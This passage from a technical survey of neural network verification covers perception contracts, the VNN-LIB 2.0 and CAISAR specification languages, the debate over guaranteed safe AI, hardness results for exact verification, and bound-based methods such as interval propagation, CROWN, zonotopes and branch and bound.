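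The safety requirement is a mathematical statement about motion, which engineers know how to prove. The requirement on the network's estimates is harder because it again involves images. What a camera records during a landing depends on the aircraft's position, the direction of the light, lens flare and the reflectivity of surfaces, and nobody has a complete formula for this relationship. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues expect full formal verification of perception models to remain challenging for the foreseeable future. They build an approximation of the perception model from the safety requirement, data and an analysis of the software that uses the model's output.

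Later work also relies on data. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, automatically generate contracts for an electric vehicle that tracks its lane and a farm robot that follows rows of crops. They report that the contracts generalise well to test images collected while the systems were running. The safety proof is rigorous if the contract holds, but the evidence that it holds comes from a sample of images, as in an ordinary accuracy test.

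Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, reverse the direction. Their contract takes the network's estimate and returns a set that contains the true value with high probability, so the controller can allow for every value in the set. In their experiments, a quadcopter landed safely with this method, while a baseline controller failed. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, look for the environmental conditions in which a system works. Their contracts use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system reaches its goal. This lets them show that an aircraft settles onto its intended course, whereas the earlier contracts showed only that a vehicle stays within certain limits.

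All these systems estimate a relative position that other instruments can measure. A correct output is harder to define for pedestrian detection. Safety requirements do determine the distance at which a car has to detect pedestrians. At 50 kilometres per hour, with a half-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 21 metres to stop. A contract could therefore require the network to detect every pedestrian in the road within that distance, plus some margin, and accept any answer about people farther away. Testing the contract still depends on somebody's judgement of which objects in the test images are pedestrians.

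The automotive industry often uses a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Unlike a formal proof, a safety case can openly include test results and expert judgement. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) observe that developers state safety requirements for the whole driving system and performance requirements for the perception component, but give no argument connecting the two. They provide a template for that argument.

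### What specification languages can express

To use a verifier, an engineer has to write the specification in a language it accepts. The standard language is VNN-LIB, which the annual competition uses. Version 1.0 suits local robustness and little else. The table shows the main faults that *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out to correct.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
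| Networks | One, with one input and one output vector | Several, each with several inputs and outputs |
| Hidden neurons | Not available | Available by name |
| Type of numbers | Unstated | Declared for each input and output |
| Grammar | Informal, so verifiers accept incompatible variants | Formal |
| Meaning of a specification | No formal definition | A mathematical definition |

With version 1.0, engineers who wanted to compare two networks had to merge them into a single file first. The file they verified was then different from the files they deployed, and the verifier couldn't reuse what it had worked out about one copy of a network for the other. In version 2.0, monotonicity in the first of two inputs looks like this, after a line that gives the version:

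```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output W float32 [1,1]))
(assert (<= X[0,0] V[0,0]))
(assert (== X[0,1] V[0,1]))
(assert (> Y[0,0] W[0,0]))
```

The second declaration makes `g` a copy of `f`. The three assertions describe a counterexample to monotonicity, in which the first input rises, the other stays the same and the output falls. An answer of "unsat" therefore proves that the network is monotone in the first input.

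The declared type `float32` means the proof has to cover the rounded arithmetic computers perform. Many verifiers instead treat a network as a function on exact real numbers. Engineers can allow this by declaring the type as `real`, but the result may then be wrong for the rounded version. Roy and colleagues checked the consistency of the whole standard in Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs.

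Alberti and colleagues' platform, CAISAR, lets engineers write specifications at a higher level and translates them for nine verification tools. It can move parts of a specification, such as arithmetic on the inputs, into the network as extra operations, so that a verifier for single networks can handle them. Alberti and colleagues use this to deal with a discrepancy in ACAS Xu, where the engineers' Property 1 concerns an intruder at least 55,947.691 feet away but the networks take rescaled numbers. The usual benchmark files therefore contain rescaled limits that mean nothing to an aircraft engineer. This is an *embedding gap*, a mismatch between the property that somebody has in mind and the property of vectors that a tool verifies.

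CAISAR adds the rescaling to the network and keeps the specification in feet, which makes verification somewhat slower. The verifier PyRAT proved six of the ten ACAS Xu properties in rescaled form but only two in the original units, and it ran out of time on the others. The Python version of Marabou reported counterexamples to three properties that the original networks satisfy.

Vehicle is a language with similar aims. One of its developers, Matthew Daggitt, also worked on VNN-LIB 2.0. Alberti and colleagues consider Vehicle promising and note that any such language must be expressive and compile to many different verifiers.

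None of these languages contains a definition of a pedestrian. VNN-LIB 2.0 provides addition, subtraction, multiplication and comparisons on the numbers in a network, plus "and" and "or" to combine the comparisons. An engineer can also declare a specification network alongside the network under test and write Xie and colleagues' stop-sign property directly, which version 1.0 did not allow. But someone still has to supply the specification network and justify trusting its outputs.

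### Guaranteed safe AI

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can write such definitions for advanced AI systems. Proponents of *guaranteed safe AI* want each system to come with a proof of safety, which requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm. Some proponents think a determined effort could make the approach work fairly soon.

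Like a perception contract, this scheme states its requirement in terms of the world, so nobody has to define safety as a pattern in the network's outputs. It also depends on the world model, just as the lane-keeping proof depends on the equation for the car's motion. If the road is icy and the car doesn't move as the equation predicts, the proof doesn't apply.

Sceptics think this dependence defeats the proposal for the threats that matter most. Engineers on the Perseverance mission used formal verification to look for faults in the Mars lander's software, but they had no proof that the lander would reach the ground safely. Carmakers have spent heavily on autonomous vehicles, and none can prove that its cars won't crash. A cautious world model that allows other drivers to do anything doesn't solve this, because some sequence of their actions always ends in a collision and the proof fails.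 The modeller has to estimate how likely drivers are to take different actions.

Biology is harder still. Suppose the specification forbids a DNA synthesis machine from making anything harmful. Sceptics argue that predicting the effect of a new viral genome would require simulating a human body over years of its life. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a proof about the machine's design, a buyer would have to inspect the actual machine to know that it matches the design.

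Defenders reply that the sceptics are attacking a much broader goal than the one proposed. The proposal includes synthesis machines that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, and chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area. A synthesis machine can compare an order with a list of forbidden sequences without a model of the human body. One defender accepts part of the criticism of the most extreme claims for provable safety, but denies that it applies to the more careful proposals.

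The defenders are right that such a list makes a workable specification, because "this sequence is on the list" has an exact meaning. But it is much weaker than "nothing harmful", since a new, unlisted pathogen would satisfy the specification. It is hard to see what the list would contain for a chatbot that must not mislead people, since a genuine photograph can mislead out of context.

Some proponents expect AI to help build the missing models. Sceptics agree that it may speed up the search for proofs, but they see little evidence that it will soon produce usable models of biology or human behaviour. They also worry that an AI capable of building such models might already be one of the systems that need a guarantee.

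Perception contracts are a small working version of the same scheme. The world model is a set of equations for one vehicle, the specification is a lane boundary or a landing path, and test images link the camera to the equations. Even in this narrow setting, Li and colleagues list the lack of "meaningful specifications" for deep networks and the effect of light and weather on the images as the two barriers to judging whether a vision-based controller is reliable.

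## Why exact checking becomes infeasible as dimension and depth grow

Even when engineers can write both conditions as formulas, a complete verifier may need more time than anyone has. A network with two neurons is enough to show where the time goes:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

The precondition is that $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie between 0 and 1, and the postcondition is that $f(x_1, x_2) \le 1$.

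### Proof by cases

A neuron is *active* on an input if the number that enters its ReLU is positive. Once a verifier has fixed which neurons are active, only a linear formula remains, as in Bollig's example. Two neurons give four combinations:

| Neuron for $x_1 - x_2$ | Neuron for $x_2 - x_1$ | Where this happens | $f$ | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | $x_1 > x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | 1, at (1, 0) |
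| Inactive | Active | $x_2 > x_1$ | $x_2 - x_1$ | 1, at (0, 1) |
| Inactive | Inactive | $x_1 = x_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Active | Active | Nowhere | | |

The output never exceeds 1, so the specification holds.

Each case requires finding the largest value of a linear formula over a region with straight edges. This is a *linear program*, which computers can solve quickly even with thousands of variables. The difficulty is the number of cases, which doubles with every extra neuron. Ten neurons give 1,024 cases, and the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network give about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues report that, in practice, this growth limits general-purpose solvers that list the cases to very small networks.

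### Linear regions

In the example, the two neurons are never active together. Many combinations of active and inactive neurons are impossible in larger networks too, so a verifier needs to check only the *linear regions*. A linear region is a set of inputs on which the same neurons are active, so the network follows a single linear formula there.

In a network with two inputs, each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a straight line in the plane. Three lines cut the plane into at most seven regions, one fewer than the eight on/off combinations of three neurons. A hundred lines cut it into at most 5,051 regions, although 100 neurons have about $10^{30}$ combinations. With three inputs the lines become planes, and with $d$ inputs, $n$ neurons produce at most roughly $n^d$ regions.

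Inside any one of these regions the first layer is linear, so the neurons of the next layer again switch along straight lines. They can cut each region into roughly $n^d$ pieces, and every further layer can do the same to each piece. For a network with $\ell$ layers, counting the output layer but not the input, and at most $n$ neurons in each hidden layer, the number of regions is therefore at most of the order of

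$$n^{(\ell-1)d}$$

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) describe an algorithm that follows this argument in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. It lists the regions one layer at a time, then solves a linear program for each region and each inequality in the postcondition. It works for any precondition and postcondition made of linear inequalities, and its running time is the bound above times a polynomial in the problem size.

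For a three-layer network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and two inputs, the bound is $100^4 = 10^8$ regions, which a verifier could check in 28 hours at 1,000 regions per second. With the 784 inputs of a digit image, the bound is $100^{1568} = 10^{3136}$ regions.

That last figure is too high. The network has 200 hidden neurons, which allow only $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$, combinations of neuron states, and it can't have more regions than combinations. Extra inputs eventually stop raising the maximum number of regions, but by then there can be far too many for any computer to check.

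A network may also have far fewer regions than either limit permits. *Neural Network Verification for Robustness of Malware Classifiers* (Johnson, 2024) gives an example with three inputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons each. For all inputs within a distance of 1 from zero, the network's exact output set is a union of 1,250 flat-sided pieces.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Region bound | Combinations |
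|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers, two inputs | 2 | 2 × 100 | $10^8$ | $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ |
| Three layers, digit images | 784 | 2 × 100 | $10^{3136}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ |
| Johnson's example | 3 | 7 × 7 | $5.6 \times 10^{17}$ | $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 6 × 50 | $9.3 \times 10^{50}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{90}$ |

### NP-completeness

Listing regions is slow, and complexity theory gives reasons to doubt that a fast alternative exists. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem in NP is *NP-complete* if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

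Katz and colleagues argued that finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete. They started from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU evaluates this clause:

$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}\big(1 - (x_1 + x_2 + (1 - x_3))\big)$$

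If none of the three parts is true, the sum in the inner brackets is 0, so $y = 0$. If any is true, the sum is at least 1, so the ReLU outputs 0 and $y = 1$. A network can compute $y$ for each of the $m$ clauses and add the results. The total is $m$ exactly when every clause is true, so a counterexample to the claim that the total is less than $m$ solves the 3-SAT problem.

This works only if the inputs are 0 or 1. If every input is 0.5, the three parts of each clause add up to 1.5, and the network reports every clause as true. Katz and colleagues therefore added a check on each input, which computes

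$$\text{ReLU}(\epsilon - x) + \text{ReLU}(x - 1 + \epsilon)$$

for a small $\epsilon$, and required the result to lie between 0 and $\epsilon$. As printed, the check fails, because at $x = 0.5$ both terms are zero and zero is in the permitted range. The repair is easy. If the result has to equal $\epsilon$ exactly, only $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ pass.

The other half of the proof, that a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample, also had a gap. A counterexample consists of real numbers, which could take any number of digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange (2021) pointed out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that the argument needs a limit on the number of digits. Their expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves such a limit directly and extends this half of the result to every piecewise linear activation function.

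The theorem holds even for very simple networks. Sälzer and Lange showed that the verification problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) with a single hidden layer, simple specifications and very few distinct weight values.

### Networks with few inputs

The 3-SAT construction needs one input for each variable, so large formulas produce networks with many inputs. It leaves open whether verification might be easy for a network with five inputs, or for images that a few numbers could describe.

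The number of inputs $d$ can enter an algorithm's running time as a separate factor or as an exponent on the network size $N$. With $N = 1{,}000$ and $d = 10$, an algorithm that takes $2^d \cdot N$ steps needs about a million, while one that takes $N^d$ steps needs $10^{30}$. In the first case, the running time grows in proportion to $N$ when $d$ is fixed. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* in $d$ if some algorithm solves it in time bounded by a function of $d$ times a fixed power of $N$.

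Some questions about networks are tractable in this sense. A computer can decide in $(d+1)^d$ times a polynomial number of steps whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives the same output for two different inputs. For $d = 5$, the factor $(d+1)^d$ is only 7,776. Whether verification is also tractable was an open problem until Froese and colleagues proved that it is *W[1]-hard* with respect to $d$, in a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference that they extended in September 2026. A fixed-parameter algorithm for verification would therefore give one for a large family of other problems, called W[1], for which researchers believe no such algorithm exists.

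The proof starts from a problem called Multicolored Clique. Suppose a committee needs one member from each of $k$ departments, and every two members must know each other. With ten departments of 100 people each, there are $10^{20}$ possible committees. Froese and colleagues turn any instance of this problem into a network with one hidden layer and only $k$ inputs, one for each department.

Each person gets a whole number as a code, and an input selects a person by being equal to the code. The codes come from a list such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21, in which no two pairs have the same sum, so the sum of two codes identifies the pair. Three neurons together produce a narrow spike at a chosen code $\omega$:

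$$\text{ReLU}(8(x - \omega) + 1) - \text{ReLU}(16(x - \omega)) + \text{ReLU}(8(x - \omega) - 1)$$

This spike equals 1 at $x = \omega$, falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8 on either side, and stays at 0 beyond that. The network contains one spike for each person. For each pair of people from different departments who know each other, it also has a spike where the two inputs add up to the sum of their codes. The output is the total of all the spikes.

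With three departments, the input (1, 4, 13) selects three people, which adds 3 to the output. If all three know each other, the pairs add another 3 and the output is 6. If two of them are strangers, their spike is missing and the output is 5. Froese and colleagues prove that no input, whole or fractional, produces an output above 5 unless a suitable committee exists. A verifier that can determine whether the output ever exceeds 5 can therefore determine whether the company can form its committee.

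The network has one input per department, whereas the 3-SAT proof did not keep the number of inputs small. A fast way to verify networks with few inputs would therefore also give a fast way to find small committees in a huge company. The result also holds when the precondition is a box, and for networks whose weights are small and mostly zero.

W[1] is the lowest level of the W-hierarchy, a series of complexity classes. Verifying a network with $\ell$ layers is hard for level $\ell - 1$, so each additional layer raises this lower bound by one level.

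The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* is the stronger assumption that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables on some formulas. If it is true, no algorithm can verify all networks of a fixed depth in time whose exponent grows more slowly than linearly in $d$. Froese and colleagues therefore call enumerating the regions "essentially optimal".

The theorem rules out an algorithm whose exponent stays the same as inputs are added, but it leaves room for large improvements. For one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and ten inputs, the region bound is $10^{30}$. An algorithm that halved the exponent would need around $10^{15}$ steps, which a large computer can manage. Froese and colleagues list whether such an algorithm exists as an open question.

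### Deep networks with a single input

Depth makes verification hard even for a network with only one input, because successive layers can extract several choices from one number. Suppose we want to know whether a logical formula with ten variables, numbered 0 to 9, can be made true by setting exactly three of them to true and the rest to false. The input 472 represents setting variables 4, 7 and 2 to true. The first hidden layer counts how many of the thresholds 100, 200, …, 900 the input reaches, which gives the digit 4. Subtracting 400 leaves 72, from which the next layer extracts the 7, and the layer after that extracts the 2. The remaining layers evaluate the formula on these choices and produce a positive output only if the formula is true.

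More choices require more digits and therefore more layers, but the network still needs only one input. Froese and colleagues conclude that verification is NP-hard for networks with one input and unlimited depth, and that under the Exponential Time Hypothesis the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to the number of layers.

A version of the digit construction, with several inputs that each carry several digits, also rules out an exponent that grows only like $\ell + d$ instead of $(\ell - 1)d$. For ACAS Xu, with seven layers and five inputs, these formulas give 12 and 30. Putting a decoder in front of the network to reduce the number of inputs does not necessarily make exact checking easier, since the decoder adds layers.

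### Lipschitz constants

A verifier could compute the network's *Lipschitz constant*, the largest possible ratio of output change to input change, and use it to find a safe radius for every image instead of checking one ball at a time. Suppose no score of an image classifier can move by more than 4 times the largest change in any pixel, and the winning score leads by 1. That lead shrinks by at most 8 times the largest pixel change, so the label stays the same if every pixel changes by less than 1/8.

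Computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, and W[1]-hard with respect to $d$, even with one hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, even estimating the constant to within any factor, however large, is hard. Take a network for which it is hard to tell whether the output is ever positive, and add one more ReLU at the end. If the original output is never positive, the new network is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is zero. Otherwise the constant is greater than zero. An estimate that is right to within any factor distinguishes these two cases, so computing one is at least as hard as deciding whether the original output is ever positive.

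Froese and colleagues found an exception for *input-convex* networks, in which every weight after the first layer is zero or positive, as in the two-neuron example at the start of this section. If the change in the input is measured by adding up the changes in all coordinates, the constant can be computed in polynomial time. If it is measured by the largest change in any coordinate, as in local robustness, their method needs $2^d$ linear programs for $d$ inputs, which is 32 for five inputs but about $10^{236}$ for a digit image. Input-convex networks are also limited to convex functions, whose graphs never bend downwards, and this rules out much of what classifiers have to do.

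### Worst cases and trained networks

These theorems all concern the worst case. A network produced by ordinary training isn't built to encode a committee problem, and it might be much easier to verify. ACAS Xu supports this. Its region bound is near $10^{51}$, and a more careful count that adds up the possible pieces layer by layer still allows about $10^{38}$. Yet Katz and colleagues settled most of the properties they tried, using a tool that checked only a tiny fraction of the possible cases.

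Reluplex sometimes has to *split*, meaning that it assumes a neuron is active, examines the consequences, and then does the same for inactive. Proving Property 3, about an intruder straight ahead, took 52,080 splits across 42 networks, an average of 1,240 per network. Proving Property 1, about a distant and much slower intruder, took an average of about 37,000 splits on each of the 41 networks where the proof succeeded. Reluplex ran out of time on the other four.

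A precondition that covers only a small region explains part of this. In the two-neuron network, suppose that $x_1$ lies between 0.6 and 1 and $x_2$ between 0 and 0.4. Then $x_1 - x_2$ is at least 0.2, so one neuron is always active, the other never is, and neither needs to be split. Reluplex computes such bounds throughout its search. Each split narrows the ranges of other neurons and may determine whether they are active too. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 per cent of the neurons was enough to determine the rest.

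Thirty neurons could still produce a billion combinations. The tool avoids checking most of them by abandoning a branch, and every region in it, as soon as the limits contradict each other. If the contradiction follows from the fifth of eight nested splits, the tool immediately undoes the three later ones.

Reluplex also puts off splitting for as long as possible. It treats a ReLU's input and output as separate variables, lets them temporarily violate the ReLU function, and repairs the violation by adjusting one of them. It splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. In a test with eight simple properties, the commercial solver Gurobi quickly solved the three that needed no splitting and failed to solve the other five within four hours. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

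These results don't show that trained networks are easy to verify in general, because the ACAS Xu networks are small and most of the preconditions are narrow. Johnson lists both the size of the network and the "volume" of the input set as continuing obstacles. He reports tests on a classifier that sorts pictures made from malware files into 25 families. When the permitted change per pixel rose from one brightness level to three, the tool NNV's average time per picture rose from 85 to 710 seconds. Another tool, nnenum, still averaged around 40 seconds, so the time depends on the method as well as the network.

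Knowing in advance which networks are easy to verify would help. Froese and colleagues note that small, sparse weights don't guarantee this, since the hard one-hidden-layer networks they construct already have such weights. An assumption that keeps the number of regions small would have to be very specific, and they don't know which assumptions would be natural or whether networks trained on real data satisfy them. They suggest training networks to be easy to verify, or choosing special architectures.

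If the usual assumptions hold, the theorems therefore rule out an algorithm that is exact, fast and successful on every network. They don't rule out a proof for any particular network, even a very large one. An incomplete verifier can be fast, for instance if it computes an upper bound on the output instead of the true maximum. But Froese and colleagues show that approximating the maximum over a box to within any constant factor is also hard, so every fast method of computing such bounds will be loose by an arbitrarily large factor on some networks.

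## Approximate checking with bounds, and how the bounds loosen

An incomplete verifier saves time by computing a number that the output can't exceed, instead of the true maximum. If this bound is too high to prove the specification, it may or may not hold.

The two-neuron network from the previous section shows what can go wrong:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

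It computes $|x_1 - x_2|$, so its largest value is 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1.

### Interval bounds

*Interval bound propagation* computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, one layer at a time, starting from the inputs.

| Quantity | Computed limits | True range |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| $x_2 - x_1$ | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
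| Each neuron after its ReLU | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| $f$ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |

The bounds are exact in every row except the last. The first neuron reaches 1 only at (1, 0), and the second only at (0, 1). An interval shows how large a neuron can get but not which inputs make it large, so adding the two upper limits treats both neurons as if they could reach 1 on the same input. The resulting bound is 2, so the verifier can't prove $f \le 1$.

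Splitting on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$ fixes this. If $x_1 - x_2$ is zero or positive, the second neuron outputs 0 and $f$ is at most 1. The same bound holds when it is negative, because the first neuron then outputs 0.

A verifier can also split the inputs. If it cuts the square into quarters, the interval bound is 1 on each, which proves the specification with four boxes instead of two cases. But halving every input of a 784-pixel image gives $2^{784}$ boxes. Input splitting therefore suits networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, while verifiers for image classifiers mostly split on neurons.

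### How the error grows with depth

Suppose a layer turns the plane by 45 degrees, with biases large enough to keep every ReLU active:

$$v_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} v + b$$

A square that goes through this layer comes out standing on one corner. Interval bounds can only describe upright boxes, and the smallest upright box around the turned square is $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ times as wide as the original. The next layer turns this larger box, and the width grows by the same factor again. After ten layers the computed box is $(\sqrt 2)^{10} = 32$ times as wide as the original.

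Ten turns of 45 degrees add up to one and a quarter full turns, so the true set is an upright square of the original size, but the computed box has 1,024 times its area. More dimensions make this worse, because a suitable rotation of 784 coordinates can make the box 28 times as wide in a single layer.

ReLUs add a second source of error. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, call a neuron *stable* if the computed interval for its ReLU's input doesn't cross zero. A stable neuron is either always active or always inactive, so its ReLU adds no error. An *unstable* neuron might be either, and allowing for both loosens the verifier's bounds. This error compounds from layer to layer, and the final bounds are often too loose to decide whether the property holds. The two sources of error also reinforce each other, since a wider interval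 is more likely to cross zero.

The looseness of the bounds depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), includes a benchmark made with ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable while the network's outputs stay the same. The rewriting doesn't change whether the specification holds, but it makes the specification harder to prove.

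### Linear relaxations and zonotopes

Tighter methods keep some record of how neurons depend on each other. Suppose the number $z$ entering a ReLU lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive. The graph of the ReLU is a bent line from $(l, 0)$ through $(0, 0)$ to $(u, u)$. The smallest convex region that contains it is the triangle with those three corners:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) \ge 0, \qquad \text{ReLU}(z) \ge z, \qquad \text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

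Replacing the ReLU with these inequalities is a *linear relaxation*. In the two-neuron network, $z = x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron outputs at most $(z + 1)/2$. The second receives $-z$ and outputs at most $(-z + 1)/2$. When the verifier adds these two upper bounds, $z$ cancels, leaving an exact bound of 1 without a split.

A verifier could give all the triangles in a network to a linear programming solver, but this is slow for large networks. The CROWN family of methods uses only one line above and one line below each ReLU. The lower line can have any slope between 0 and 1, and α-CROWN adjusts these slopes to get the best final bound.

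*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on the same 30 problems about handwritten digits. TorchLean is a framework for defining and verifying neural networks inside Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Its interval bounds proved none of the 30 specifications, and its version of CROWN proved 6. An external α-CROWN tool found bounds tight enough for 13, though Lean had not checked those bounds.

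*Zonotopes* preserve dependence in a different way. A zonotope is a centre $c$ plus fixed vectors $g_1, \dots, g_q$, the generators, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1:

$$\{\,c + \beta_1 g_1 + \dots + \beta_q g_q \;:\; -1 \le \beta_i \le 1\,\}$$

For the unit square, $x_1 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\beta_1$ and $x_2 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\beta_2$. A linear layer multiplies the centre and the generators by its weight matrix and adds the bias to the centre. The result is exact, so ten turns of 45 degrees cause no widening.

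Only unstable ReLUs introduce an error. For $z$ between −1 and 1, the ReLU's output lies between $\tfrac12 z$ and $\tfrac12 z + \tfrac12$. The verifier writes this output as $\tfrac12 z + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14\beta_3$, where the new factor $\beta_3$ stands for the unknown error. The second neuron's output becomes $-\tfrac12 z + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14\beta_4$. Their sum is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\beta_3 + \tfrac14\beta_4$, which is again at most 1.

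### The limits of convex relaxations

The exact results above are lucky. Take Bollig's network for the larger of two numbers and let both inputs lie between 0 and 1. One of its three hidden neurons is always zero and another always outputs $x_2$, so the network computes

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$$

The triangle relaxation bounds the ReLU above by $(x_1 - x_2 + 1)/2$, so the output is at most $(x_1 + x_2 + 1)/2$. This bound reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), although the true maximum is 1. Interval bounds would give 2, so the relaxation halves the error, but no choice of slopes removes the rest.

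Rewriting the network to compute the same function can't always make the bounds exact either. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that a relaxation that treats neurons one at a time cannot give exact bounds on every box of inputs for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers. In practice, such relaxations lose a lot of precision. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds these relaxations allow for networks that classify digits and small photographs. The bounds did little to close the gap between the robustness that faster relaxations could prove and the upper limit on robustness found by attacks.

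A *multi-neuron relaxation* constrains several neurons jointly. Call the outputs of the two relevant neurons in Bollig's network $a = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $b = \text{ReLU}(x_2)$. On the unit square, $a + b$ never exceeds 1, and adding this inequality makes the bound exact. Finding useful inequalities takes a lot of computation because a large network has an enormous number of neuron groups to choose from. Mao, Zhang and Vechev showed in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even these relaxations can't give exact bounds for all networks, however many neurons they combine, unless the verifier also splits the input region or adds neurons to the network.

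### Branch and bound

Most leading verifiers use *branch and bound*, which combines splitting with bounds that are quick to compute. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin by which the output satisfies the postcondition. If the bound is positive, the specification holds; if it is negative, the verifier splits on a neuron and bounds each of the two subproblems. The proof is complete once every subproblem has a positive bound.

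In Bollig's network, one split is enough to show that the output is at most 1. The output is $x_1$ if the neuron for $x_1 - x_2$ is active and $x_2$ if it is inactive, and both $x_1$ and $x_2$ are at most 1.

Splitting removes the relaxation error one neuron at a time. Once the verifier has split on every neuron, only linear formulas remain, and linear programming gives the exact answer. Splitting on every neuron would produce the exponential number of cases from the previous section, so the method is fast only if good bounds settle most branches early.

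A split usually improves the bound, but not always, because α,β-CROWN readjusts its slopes for each subproblem and may end up with worse ones. Ren and colleagues examined α,β-CROWN's search on five networks. On four of them, more than 97 per cent of the paths through the search tree had bounds that never got worse. On the fifth, 72 per cent did. Their tool relies on this pattern to split several neurons at once and then search for the depth at which the proof first succeeds. The tool reduced average running time by 17 to 30 per cent.

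Verifiers can also reuse earlier proofs. If one proof shows that every vector in some box at the third layer leads to a safe output, the verifier can stop a later query at that layer if the query's bounds there fit inside the box. Das and colleagues found that this helps only when the queries leave mostly the same neurons stable. Otherwise the shared box has to include so many unstable neurons that the verifier probably can't prove it safe. Their tool decides when reuse is worthwhile and was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier method of reuse.

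### Working backwards from unsafe outputs

The *preimage* of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that the network maps into that set. A verifier that encloses the preimage of the unsafe outputs has proved that every input outside the enclosure is safe, so it can ignore those inputs.

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, do this with zonotopes. In their example, the inputs form a square centred on zero, with $x_1 = \beta_1/\sqrt2$ and $x_2 = \beta_2/\sqrt2$. The network turns the square by 45 degrees, adds 1 to the first coordinate and applies a ReLU to both. The first neuron is always active, so its output is

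$$y_1 = 1 + \tfrac12\beta_1 - \tfrac12\beta_2$$

Suppose outputs with $y_1 \ge 1.5$ are unsafe. Substituting the formula for $y_1$ gives $\beta_1 - \beta_2 \ge 1$. The factors $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ also determine the input, so the verifier can use this inequality to locate the unsafe inputs. They fill one corner of the square, an eighth of its area, and the verifier can discard the rest.

In this example, $y_1$ has no error factors. When a formula contains them, the verifier has to allow for their worst values, so the region it keeps contains every unsafe input and usually some safe ones. But a smaller region gives tighter bounds, which let the verifier shrink the region again. If nothing remains after several rounds, the specification holds.

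The verifier can also use this formula to find candidate counterexamples. The largest value of $y_1$ is 2, at $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = -1$. The verifier runs the network on the corresponding input to check whether the output is really unsafe, which it is in this example. On a benchmark of 1,080 specifications about sentences, this method found 647 counterexamples in its first 50 iterations, while a standard attack that follows the network's gradient found 257.

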